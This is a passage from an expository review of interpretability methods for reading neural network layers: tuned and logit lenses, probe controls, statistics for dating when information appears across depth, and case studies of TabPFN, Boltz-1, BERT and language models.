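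The tuned lens can make a computation visible much earlier in the network than the logit lens does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes a phrase that starts with "best of times" and should continue with "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant computation appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, it was visible from layer 3, where one unit already promoted "worst", and a unit at layer 5 decoded to "opposite". The tuned lens also raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

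Training a decoder for each layer does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where a language model receives parts of an image. Across four combinations of language model and image encoder, the tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one and did worse in the other three. In the combination where the logit lens worked best, the tuned lens gave more interpretable readings in early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind at layers 24 to 31. A likely cause is that the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final output, which may be a poor target at image positions because there is usually no next word to predict.

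The total size of the decoders can also matter. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that a separate map for each of the many components inside every layer would add up to nearly half the size of the model under study.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and yield predictions that resemble the final output. On the spider prompt, the logit lens showed "spider" in Gemma 3 4B a few layers before the answer, "eight". A tuned lens for those layers would be penalised for showing "spider", because its loss compares its prediction with the final output, "eight". If an affine map can convert states about spiders into "eight", training will favour that map, and "spider" will disappear from the readings. The tuned lens is thus better for finding when the final answer becomes predictable than for finding what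 the network worked out on the way.

### Weak and strong decoders

Suppose that a layer holds two numbers u and v, each 0 or 1, and that the answer is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A linear probe trained on all four combinations in equal numbers can do no better than always guess ½, so its R² is 0. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

which equals the answer in every case, so its R² is 1. If the network has not yet compared u and v, the nonlinear probe made the comparison itself, and its success exaggerates the network's progress. But a network could also use these same four states as a code for an answer that it has already worked out. In that case the linear probe missed the answer.

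Making a decoder weaker or stronger therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Even a linear probe can do some of the task itself. If the answer is u + v, the probe can add two numbers that the network has never combined.

### Controls

Several controls estimate how much of a score comes from the decoder:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher retrains the same decoder on labels that carry no information. For a probe that tells nouns from verbs, each word can receive a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have computed labels that the researcher has just invented, so any accuracy above chance on new sentences comes from recognising words. If the probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the invented ones, the 97% says little about grammar.
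- **Random representations.** The researcher trains the probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Such a network still passes on much of its input in scrambled form. A probe on the raw input is a cheaper version of the same control. Only the excess over these baselines can reflect what the network learned.
- **Limited capacity.** The researcher restricts the probe's hidden units, weights or training examples and plots the score against the restriction. If a linear probe does as well as a large one, the information is in an accessible form. If the score climbs only as the probe grows, the probe may be doing the work.

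A learned lens needs its own checks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) checks that a lens with its map fixed at the identity reproduces the logit lens, and that a reading at full depth reproduces the model's output.

### The model's output or the true answer

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to predict the model's own output so that training would not push the lens to learn more than the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019 for probes trained on true labels. Such a probe can identify the layer at which the correct answer becomes predictable even if the model never gives that answer, as with the language models that miscounted repeated items. Training on the model's output instead shows where the model's eventual answer becomes predictable, whether right or wrong.

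One can also train the decoder on the model's output and then score its readings against the truth. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the best possible prediction can be calculated exactly. The tuned lens's readings were closest to these ideal predictions at early to middle layers, and later layers moved the output slightly away. This closeness is better evidence than a supervised probe would provide, because the lens never saw the ideal predictions in training and so could not have learned them from its target. The paper's tentative explanation for the shift in later layers is that patterns learned in the model's original training, useful on ordinary text, take over there.

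Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models when the questions were preceded by worked examples with wrong answers. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at a fairly early layer and fell to chance at the last one. So a lens trained to imitate the final output does not always repeat it, although it may still hide intermediate steps in other cases.

### Early answers in TabPFN

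TabPFN is a transformer trained on a very large number of synthetic datasets to make predictions from tables. Given a table in which only some rows have labels, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. Version 2 has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 192 numbers for each cell. The label cell of an unlabelled row starts as a placeholder, and the output head reads only this cell.

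In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) ran TabPFN v2 on tables generated from known formulas, including the linear z = αx + βy and the compound z = a·b + c. They trained linear probes to predict z from the test rows' states after each layer, and also applied the model's own head to each layer. The probes recovered z very well from layer 5. The head's outputs were in the right range only from about layer 7 and converged on the answer around layer 8. The researchers concluded that the model computes the answer early and then uses several more layers to convert it into the form the head requires, which they describe as a degree of inefficiency on simple tasks.

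The conversion part of this account is plausible, but the probe result is weak evidence that the model had finished the computation by layer 5. At the same layer, linear probes on the label cell could also recover a, b, c and the product a·b. A linear probe can add a·b and c, so the addition may happen in the probe. The multiplication is also uncertain, because if a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best linear formula in a, b and c predicts z with an R² of 18/19, or about 0.95, without multiplying. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, such a formula can't predict the product at all. A probe on the raw inputs would show how much the range of the inputs matters.

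The study also reports that a·b is highly decodable in the middle layers and fades later, and interprets this as a sign that the model follows the order of operations. But the probe for a·b, which used all the cells in a row, improved sharply at layer 6, one layer after the answer became readable in the label cell. The two probes read different parts of the state, so comparing their curves can't show whether the model computed the product before the answer that depends on it. In the label cell alone, the inputs, the product and the answer all became readable at layer 5.

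The researchers also probed for the coefficients α and β. When they ran the model separately on many datasets and pooled the states, the probe failed even on its training data. When they merged the datasets into one table, with an extra column that identified the coefficient pair, the probe worked well. They concede that the successful probe probably recognised which dataset a row came from instead of decoding the coefficients. A shuffled-label control, with coefficients randomly reassigned to the values of the extra column, would test this.

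Probes with more hidden layers scored lower, which the researchers took as evidence that the model stores these quantities linearly. But a deeper probe can represent any function that a linear probe can, so its lower score reflects training problems such as overfitting, and at most shows that the extra capacity was unnecessary. The researchers report no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network, and they leave causal tests to future work.

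Other studies also found that trained decoders can recover more from intermediate layers than the model's own output head can. In an earlier study of the same model, *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2025) gave each layer its own copy of the output head and trained it on about 820,000 synthetic datasets. These heads did much better than the original one at intermediate layers, and the head for layer 5 matched the full model on average over 34 small real datasets. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) likewise found that TabPFN v2 needs a separate decoder for each layer. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) did the same for six models of this kind. In TabPFN v2 and 2.5, they found a stretch of layers where the retrained heads stopped improving but the original head kept improving,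 as would be expected if those layers were converting the representation to the original head's format.

In contrast, in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a new linear classifier for each of 49 real datasets and could decode almost nothing from the early layers of TabPFN v2. Average accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9, counting layers from 0.

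| Study of TabPFN v2 | Decoder | Training data for the decoder | Layer where the answer is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Model's own head | None | About 8 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Linear probe | Toy arithmetic, true answers | 5 |
| Küken and colleagues | Retrained output head | About 820,000 synthetic datasets | 5 |
| Biloš and colleagues | Linear probe | Labelled rows of each real dataset | 9, counting from 0 |

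The decoders differ as well as the tasks. A head trained across hundreds of thousands of datasets can learn how the model generally encodes classes, while a probe fitted to one dataset has to learn this from a few rows. The linear classifier's training data may also be flawed. The states of labelled rows contain the label, so a classifier trained on them can learn to read off the given label, which does not help with an unlabelled row. This could explain some of the near-chance scores in the early layers. To avoid this problem, Balef and colleagues trained their own probes only on rows whose labels the model had not seen.

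At layer 9, each unlabelled row draws mostly on a handful of labelled rows, and an attention-weighted vote among their labels closely tracks the model's predictions. When Biloš and colleagues replaced these attention weights with uniform ones, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the score from always choosing the most common class. So the model's own answer depends on layer 9, even if a retrained head can predict the label four layers earlier. The researchers also skipped the feed-forward part of the first block. A probe trained on the intact network then lost 37.6 percentage points at layer 9, while a probe retrained on the damaged states still recovered the labels above chance. Some class information survived in a form that the rest of the network could not use. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) used activation patching and ablation to study TabPFN-2.5 on two synthetic datasets.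 Removing one particular attention head did the most damage on both, but the layer with the largest effect depended on the task.

Later layers still improve predictions, even when an early layer can be decoded well. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, fitted a separate decoder to each of the 24 layers of the newer TabPFN-3. Across 72 classification tasks, accuracy rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. By layer 9, 72% of predictions had settled on their final class. The gain from further layers was largest for rows whose nearest neighbours in the table belonged to a different class. Since each layer had its own decoder, a mismatch with the model's head cannot explain the whole improvement, so the later layers must do more than convert a finished answer into a form the head can read.

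## When does a curve over depth show that one thing was computed before another?

The studies of TabPFN placed the same answer at layer 5 or at layer 9, depending on the decoder. Researchers compare two such depths to infer the order of a computation. In a typical case, they find that a probe predicts X from layer 5 onwards and Y only from layer 20, and conclude that the network solves X first and then uses it to solve Y.

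Suppose X can first be decoded at layer 5 and Y at layer 20. This shows that the network computed X before Y only if X was missing from the state before layer 5 and Y was missing before layer 20. The gap between the two depths also has to be larger than chance or the choice of threshold could produce, and Y has to depend on X.

### From two curves to an order

Some quantities are readable at every layer tested. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) trained probes to classify a language model's states as rejecting, neutral or sycophantic (giving in to the user's view). Accuracy was between 94.5% and 97.3% at all 11 layers tested, from layer 5 to layer 29. Because accuracy was already high at layer 5, the first layer tested, the curve doesn't show where the classes first became readable.

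One remedy is to probe each layer's update instead of the running sum. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on the update h_(l+1) − h_l, which removes much of the information that was already in the state. It also trains the classifier on examples in one vocabulary and tests it on another, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising particular words. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a layer computes its update from the existing state and may write a second copy of X. The probe would then detect X in that layer's update even though an earlier layer had already computed it.

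Layer 20 may also mark only a change in the format of Y. The choice of threshold alone can determine which property appears first. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no properties for which guessing scores 50%. The probe score for Y starts to rise after layer 8 and gains 1 point per layer, while the score for X starts to rise after layer 10 and gains 5 points per layer. If "readable" means above 50.5%, Y appears at layer 9 and X at layer 11. If it means above 55%, X appears at layer 12 and Y at layer 14. If it means above 65%, X appears at layer 14 and Y at layer 24. Raising the threshold on the same curves reverses the order and then widens the gap from two layers to ten. A strong signal crosses a high threshold sooner than a weak one, even if both start at the same layer.

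Even if the depths are right, X and Y may come from separate computations that run side by side. If X takes 5 layers and Y takes 20, the curves look the same whether or not Y depends on X. Depth is better evidence against dependence. A layer can't use a result that only a later layer produces, so if a network really computes Y at layer 5 and X at layer 20, Y does not depend on X. This argument fails with recycling, since block 5 of the second pass can draw on block 48 of the first. Showing that Y depends on X takes an intervention, such as activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues used to swap activations between runs.

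### Chance runs of layers

Researchers often set the threshold for counting a label as readable by shuffling the labels. At each tested layer of a language model, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shuffles the labels 200 times, reruns the whole probing procedure each time and requires the real accuracy to beat the shuffled results. This is a sound test of whether a label is readable at a given layer, but finding where a signal first appears means testing many layers. With 48 layers and a 5% error rate at each, an average of 2.4 layers would pass by chance even if the label were readable at none of them.

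One fix is to require several consecutive layers above the threshold and call the first of them the onset. This would work very well if the layers were independent. Three particular layers would then all pass by chance with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A run of three can start at 46 places in a stack of 48 layers, so the chance of a run anywhere would be at most 46 × 0.0125%, or about 0.6%.

The states at neighbouring layers are strongly dependent, because each state is the previous one plus an update. If every update had the same variance and were unrelated to the others, the correlation between the states after layers l and l + 1 would be √(l/(l+1)). That is 0.71 between layers 1 and 2 and 0.95 between layers 10 and 11. A probe trained on shuffled labels sometimes scores well because a pattern in the state happens to match them. Most of that pattern remains one layer later, where it raises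 the probe's score again. If the scores at neighbouring layers are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, then when one layer exceeds the 5% threshold by chance, the next also exceeds it about 64% of the time.

*One Mistake, Three Layers* tested what this does to the three-layer rule. The researchers generated 200 synthetic proteins of 40 to 90 residues, with 65 successive stages in place of a network's layers, and labelled about 12% of the residues as belonging to a binding pocket. They added a pocket signal that was exactly zero before a chosen stage and rose smoothly afterwards, so the true onset was known. The noise at each stage was

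noise_l = ρ · noise_(l−1) + √(1 − ρ²) · fresh noise

The stages have independent noise when ρ = 0 and resemble neighbouring transformer blocks when ρ = 0.9. The table gives the recovered onsets, with bootstrap intervals in brackets. The researchers obtained these intervals by resampling the proteins with replacement and recomputing the onset each time.

| Signal | True onset | Three stages, ρ = 0 | Three stages, ρ = 0.9 | Five stages, ρ = 0.9 |
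|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 [14–20] | 20 [0–21] | 20 [20–21] |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 [5–5] | 5 [0–5] | 5 [1–5] |
| Weak | 20 | 22 [0–23] | 1 [0–22] | 20 [0–22] |
| None | None | None | None | None |

With correlated noise and a weak signal, the three-stage rule put the onset at stage 1, nineteen stages too early. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which runs from 0 to 1 and is about equal to the share of positives, here 0.12, when residues are ranked at random. The weak curve stayed between 0.122 and 0.164, close enough to the threshold of 0.132 for correlated noise to lift three consecutive early stages above it. The rule found an onset in every resample, so the only warning was that the interval for the onset covered a third of the depth.

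Requiring five stages gave the right answer, but the interval for the weak signal was still 0 to 22. The researchers treat an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved, even when the point estimate is correct. The nineteen-stage error comes from one simulated curve, and they chose five stages because that value worked on these simulations, so the results don't show how often each rule would fail on a real network.

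### A rule calibrated on shuffled labels

The corrected procedure estimates the error rate from the network under study:

1. Shuffle the pocket labels within each protein, so that every protein keeps its number of pocket residues. Refit the probe on the shuffled labels at every layer, using the same shuffle throughout. The scores form one null curve across depth.
2. Repeat this to get 100 null curves.
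3. At each layer, take the 96th smallest of the 100 null scores as the threshold. Another null score would exceed it with probability of at most 5/101, or just under 5%.
4. Call a layer the onset if it and the next four layers all score above their own thresholds, and no earlier layer meets this condition.
5. Test each null curve against thresholds built from the other 99, and count how many produce an onset. This is the false-positive rate of the rule.

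Using the same shuffle at every layer is essential. With a new shuffle each time, an accidental match at layer 10 would not carry over to layer 11, so the null curves would lose the correlation between layers that causes the problem. The three-layer rule would then seem to have an error rate of about 0.6%. Brain imaging has a similar problem. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* simulated time series with a modest correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring points. Permuting the points one by one gave at least one false positive in 81% of the simulated datasets, instead of the intended 5%. Permuting them in blocks of 20 or more brought the rate close to 5%.

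The researchers applied the procedure to a real network, the 48-block trunk of Boltz-1, and measured these false-positive rates across four groups of proteins:

| Consecutive layers required | If layers were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 68–71% |
| 2 | At most 12% | 22–32% |
| 3 | At most 0.6% | 12–17% |
| 4 | At most 0.03% | 5–9% |
| 5 | At most 0.001% | 4–7% |

With three layers, the measured rate is at least twenty times the rate for independent layers. With one layer, it is below the rate for independent layers, because correlated layers provide fewer separate opportunities for a chance result. Each rate was measured on 100 null curves, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points near 5%. The five-layer results are therefore compatible with the intended rate.

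These rates are for curves with no signal at any layer, so they do not measure how often the rule dates a real but weak signal to the wrong layer, which was the original failure.

Requiring five consecutive points is also not right for all data. The consecutive-point rule came from neuroscience, where Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, simulated recordings of brain activity sampled ten times a second and smoothed over half a second. Requiring three consecutive points, about half the smoothing period, left too many false positives. Requiring five, the full period, brought the rate down to the intended level or below. The run has to last longer than the noise does, so five layers could be too few in a network whose layers each change the state less than Boltz-1's do.

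A more basic objection is that an onset is a claim that a curve shows no effect before some point and a lasting effect after it. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, argues that running a separate test at each point does not test this claim. A researcher who picks the first significant point treats the earlier, non-significant points as proof of no effect and never tests whether they differ from the later ones. In simulated brain recordings with a true onset at 160 milliseconds, five corrections for multiple tests gave median onsets 22 to 44 milliseconds late. The least biased of the five placed the onset too early in 32% of runs. An algorithm that looks for the point where a curve's mean and variance change had a similar bias, 24 milliseconds late, but placed the onset too early in only 5.6% of runs.

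The estimated onset is usually too late, because the signal has to grow before a test can detect it. A run of layers that crosses the threshold by chance can also make the estimate too early. *One Mistake, Three Layers* cites Rousselet's recommendation of change-point methods but kept the threshold rule, which it had fixed in advance. A change-point method would also need some layers without signal at the start of the curve.

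### Binding pockets in Boltz-1

Boltz-1 is an openly available model of the AlphaFold 3 type that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Researchers ran it on 1,820 proteins whose structures appeared after its training data ended in September 2021, and held out 534 for testing. They trained linear probes after each of the trunk's 48 blocks to predict which residues line a pocket. About one in fifteen residues does. One set of probes used the trunk's 384 numbers per residue, another used averages of the pair representation, and a third used both.

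To find out whether pocket information becomes readable at a later layer in unfamiliar cases, the researchers divided the test proteins by whether the training period included related proteins and whether it included a similar pocket. The table gives the results for the probes on the per-residue numbers, counting layers from 0.

| Protein family | Pocket | Test proteins | Onset | Accumulation depth | Peak AUPRC |
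|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 152 | 0 | 15 | 0.540 |
| Familiar | Novel | 122 | 0 | 22 | 0.270 |
| Novel | Familiar | 136 | 0 | 14 | 0.609 |
| Novel | Novel | 124 | 0 | 17 | 0.476 |

Pocket membership was readable at all 48 blocks, so the onset was layer 0 in all four groups. The researchers therefore reported that the planned comparison of onsets was uninformative.

They had also specified a second statistic, the accumulation depth. If M_l is the score at layer l, the accumulation depth is the first layer where

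M_l ≥ M_0 + 0.9 × (highest M − M_0)

For example, a curve that starts at 0.20 and peaks at 0.60 has to reach 0.56, which is 90% of the rise. The statistic gives the layer by which most of the improvement has happened, even if the quantity was readable from the start. That layer was between 14 and 27 across all four groups and all three sets of probes, and scores changed little after about layer 20.

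Novel pockets in familiar families were the slowest to reach the 90% mark with all three sets of probes. They also had the lowest scores, which may explain some of the delay. Suppose a curve rises from 0.15 to a plateau of 0.25, with random fluctuations of 0.02. Its highest value is 0.27, so the 90% mark is 0.258, which is above the plateau. The curve reaches the mark only on an upward fluctuation, perhaps many layers after the plateau began. A curve that rises to 0.60 with the same fluctuations has its mark at 0.573, below its plateau, and crosses it on the way up. The accumulation depths have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of the seven-layer difference between familiar and novel pockets in familiar families comes from this effect.

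The difference in strength is better supported. At the same layer, the median AUPRC was 0.230 for novel pockets in familiar families and 0.601 for familiar pockets in novel families, although the two groups have similar protein lengths, pocket sizes and alignment depths. The first group scored significantly below each of the other three, even after correction for all 18 comparisons. Under another definition of a familiar pocket, however, the gap between familiar and novel pockets in familiar families shrank from 0.300 to 0.087.

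The groups already differed after the first block, so the researchers concluded that blocks 2 to 48 did not create the difference. But they kept only the states from the final recycle, and the state that entered block 1 on that pass already contained the results of earlier passes through all 48 blocks. The later blocks could therefore have created the difference in an earlier pass, and it may not have been readable after block 1 of the first pass. Evidence from the alignment also reaches the trunk before block 1, through a separate module. Probing the first pass and the trunk's input would help to separate these explanations.

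The researchers first tried Boltz-2, the successor to the model they used, and found that its public checkpoint (the file of trained weights) lacked 128 parameter arrays that its published code expects. Two are missing from each of the 64 trunk blocks, in a layer normalisation inside the attention module. The code fills them with untrained starting values and the model still runs, so a researcher could decode all 64 blocks without noticing. The paper calls the resulting states partly noise. Normalisation layers usually start with a gain of one and an offset of zero, so the error may be systematic instead, but the states would still differ from those of the trained model. Other loading faults are easier to notice. PyPI's *Community-maintained fork of Boltz with bug fixes, broader compatibility, and CI* lists fixes for a crash caused by an unexpected setting and for failures caused by empty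 weight files. The report of missing arrays comes from this one study, but anyone can check it by listing the parameters that fail to load.

### Rules for reading a layer curve

1. Check that every trained weight loaded, and that the network's own final output reproduces published results.
2. Probe the input and an untrained copy of the network. If the quantity is already readable in the input, report that its onset cannot be dated.
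3. Measure every layer. Five measurements taken at every fourth layer span 17 layers, so a run of five means something different there.
4. Build null curves by shuffling labels within each protein or document, with the same shuffle at all layers. Choose the run length that brings the false-positive rate on these curves down to the intended level.
5. Give an interval with every onset, and resample groups of related examples together. In the pocket study, resampling whole protein families roughly doubled the width of the intervals compared with resampling single proteins.
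6. To claim that X comes before Y, recompute both onsets in each resample and give an interval for the difference.
7. Vary the threshold, and simulate two signals that start at the same layer but differ in strength as much as X and Y do. If the order reverses, or the simulated gap is as large as the real one, the curves do not establish an order.
8. For a network with recycling, state which pass the curve comes from.
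9. Describe the result as "this decoder can read X earlier than Y", unless an intervention on X also changes Y.

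## What order of work has been read in language models, game players and puzzle solvers?

A network can solve different subproblems in turn, each using the result of the one before, or it can form a rough answer early and improve it layer by layer. To compute 4 + 5 + 6, a network working in stages would hold 9 after some layer and 15 after a later one, with no estimate of the total before then. A network refining its answer would hold an estimate of the total throughout, say 12, then 14, then 15. Jastrzębski and colleagues describe networks as refining their answers, with each block moving the state in a direction that lowers the loss.

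The two accounts predict different results:

| Test | Staged work | One improving draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the final answer halfway | Nothing useful until the last subproblem | A rough version of the answer |
| Decode an intermediate result | Readable before the answer, and changing it changes the answer | No separate intermediate result needed |
| Skip a layer or swap two neighbours | Later steps fail | Small loss of accuracy |
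| Give a problem with more steps | The answer appears at a later layer | No fixed relation to the number of steps |

A network can also do both, at different depths or on different inputs.

### Grammar before meaning in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight labelling tasks on frozen copies of BERT. The tasks ranged from grammar to meaning and included parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words being labelled, so it depended on BERT for any information about the rest of the sentence.

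BERT can spread a property over several layers or discard it later, so the researchers did not rely on single-layer probes. For each layer l they trained a probe that could draw on that layer and every layer before it. The gain Δ_l is the score of this probe minus the score of the one that stopped at layer l − 1, and the average depth of the gains is

expected layer = (sum over l of l · Δ_l) / (sum over l of Δ_l)

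If the probe scores 60 on the input alone and 70, 78 and 80 with one, two and three layers, the gains are 10, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×8 + 3×2)/20, or 1.6.

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order at similar relative depths. Traditional language software also runs its steps in this order.

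The order held only on average. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After they identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Using a result about meaning to correct a simpler label looks more like revising a draft than following a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers searched for ambiguous sentences to show as examples, so this one doesn't show how common such revisions are.

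Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the average order but disputed the explanation. The tasks differ in context length, the distance between the first and last token that a label involves. When they computed expected layers separately for each range of lengths, several tasks had higher expected layers at greater lengths. Dependencies came at a lower layer than entities (names of people, places and organisations) in every range. But when they compared only long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with only short entities (three to five), dependencies seemed to come later. Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths widened the gap between their expected layers by 1.24 in one case and shrank it by 86% in another.

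Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 orders of seven tasks by choosing a mix of lengths for each task. Most of the 5,040 possible orders still can't be obtained from BERT, and some of the 196 require mixes that no ordinary dataset has. Still, part of the apparent progression from grammar to meaning is a progression from nearby words to distant ones. The finding is only weak evidence that BERT works in stages, because it doesn't show that BERT uses the early labels to produce the later ones.

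### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing or reordering layers tests more directly whether later layers need what earlier ones produce. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. The exceptions were at the ends of the network, where deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia models.

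If layer 11 needed a result that layer 10 had just produced, running layer 11 first should cause an error. Most pairs of middle layers seem to have no such dependence, which favours refinement. A swap of neighbours can't rule out a coarser sequence, however, in which a group of ten layers does one job and the next ten another. Lad and colleagues propose four such stages:

1. **Detokenisation.** The first layers join the pieces of a word or name. Attention here goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
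2. **Feature engineering.** Layers build up information about the context. Studies with probes find large improvements in this region, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the halfway point, many units each raise the probability of some likely tokens, and the lens readings move quickly towards the final output.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

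The researchers call their evidence tentative because the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and averages over many tokens may hide what happens to any one kind of token. The boundary between the second and third stages also rests partly on the logit lens, which would show the same flat stretch followed by rapid progress if the state merely changed format around the halfway point. The robustness results may not carry over to harder tasks. Most next tokens in ordinary text need little reasoning, and studies that remove layers generally find that performance on mathematics drops most.

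### Questions that take two steps

Two-step questions provide a clearer test, because the intermediate result is known in advance. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from the database Wikidata and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models. They removed questions that each model could answer with a piece missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", since a correct answer there would come from association. They then compared the questions each model answered correctly with those where it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

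Their decoder, Patchscopes, takes a state from one run and inserts it into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the state encoded him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for correctly answered questions. "Bridge" means the intermediate entity, here Lennon.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the word "Imagine" | Bridge, at the last word | Answer, at the last word |
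|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt. Biran and colleagues concluded that the model finds Lennon in the early layers, passes the information to the last word in the middle layers, and then finds Ono there. They confirmed the transfer partly by blocking attention from the last word to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and recording whether the answer changed.

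This order would explain some failures. If mostly early layers store facts about spouses and the model identifies Lennon too late, the state has already passed those layers. To test this, the researchers took the state at one position from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer and let the run continue. This back-patching gave the correct answer to 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position.

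These results are the best evidence for staged work in pretrained language models, but each part has a weakness. If the last word first receives Lennon and then looks up his spouse, the bridge should appear there before the answer. In three of the six models, the answer appeared in an earlier layer on average. This may be because the averages cover different sets of questions, or because the bridge is passed along in a form that Patchscopes can't decode. Patchscopes is also a strong decoder that could itself work out who performed "Imagine", so the true layers may be later than those in the table.

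The back-patching rates are harder to interpret, because the researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. With that many attempts, the model might sometimes produce the right spouse by luck, and trying the same number of random alterations would show how often. Biran and colleagues do describe the figure as a measure of potential, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

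### Whether later layers take new steps

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether models use more layers for problems with more steps. They worked mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The size of each layer's update, relative to the state it is added to, stayed steady through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply, except in the last few layers.

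The researchers next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. The updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but hardly at all when it was in the second half, although the effect on the model's prediction was about as large. Late layers therefore matter to the output but depend little on each other. Skipping late layers only at earlier words had almost no effect on predictions for the words that followed, so these layers do not seem to prepare results for later words. Logit lens predictions also began to converge on the final output about halfway through the model.

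These results fit a network whose second half refines one prediction. To test directly for work done in stages, the researchers computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence. If problems with more steps needed more layers in sequence, the score should rise with the number of steps. It did not rise with difficulty in a set of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of steps in a set of factual questions.

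The null result is weaker than it first appears. Each point came from 20 examples, and the measure takes the largest effect across examples, so one unusual problem can dominate it. Solutions to competition problems also usually include the working. If the intermediate results are already in the text, the model needs only one step to produce each new word, however long the problem is.

It also conflicts less with the two-step study than the two titles suggest. The answer's average layer in the table above falls between 38% and 51% of the depth. Both steps would then be finished by about the midpoint, and the second half would only have to convert "Yoko Ono" into the next token. This fits a measurement by Biran and colleagues, who found that in correctly answered questions, the feed-forward parts first gave the predicted token their highest score at an average of 62–87% of the depth. These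 models therefore most plausibly perform a short sequence of lookups followed by a long refinement.

Training affects this balance. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, which reuses the same layer weights at several depths, so knowledge learned for one step is available for the next. But these results come from only four worked examples.

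### Letter counts that never reach the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, describe a case in which a model's final answer seems to be worse than a draft in its earlier layers. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts, split equally among true counts of 1, 2 and 3, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

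Yet linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that the probes had not seen in training. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some information was lost between the two tokens. The study of repeated items in Qwen2.5-1.5B, described earlier, also found that the count could be decoded even when the model's output was wrong.

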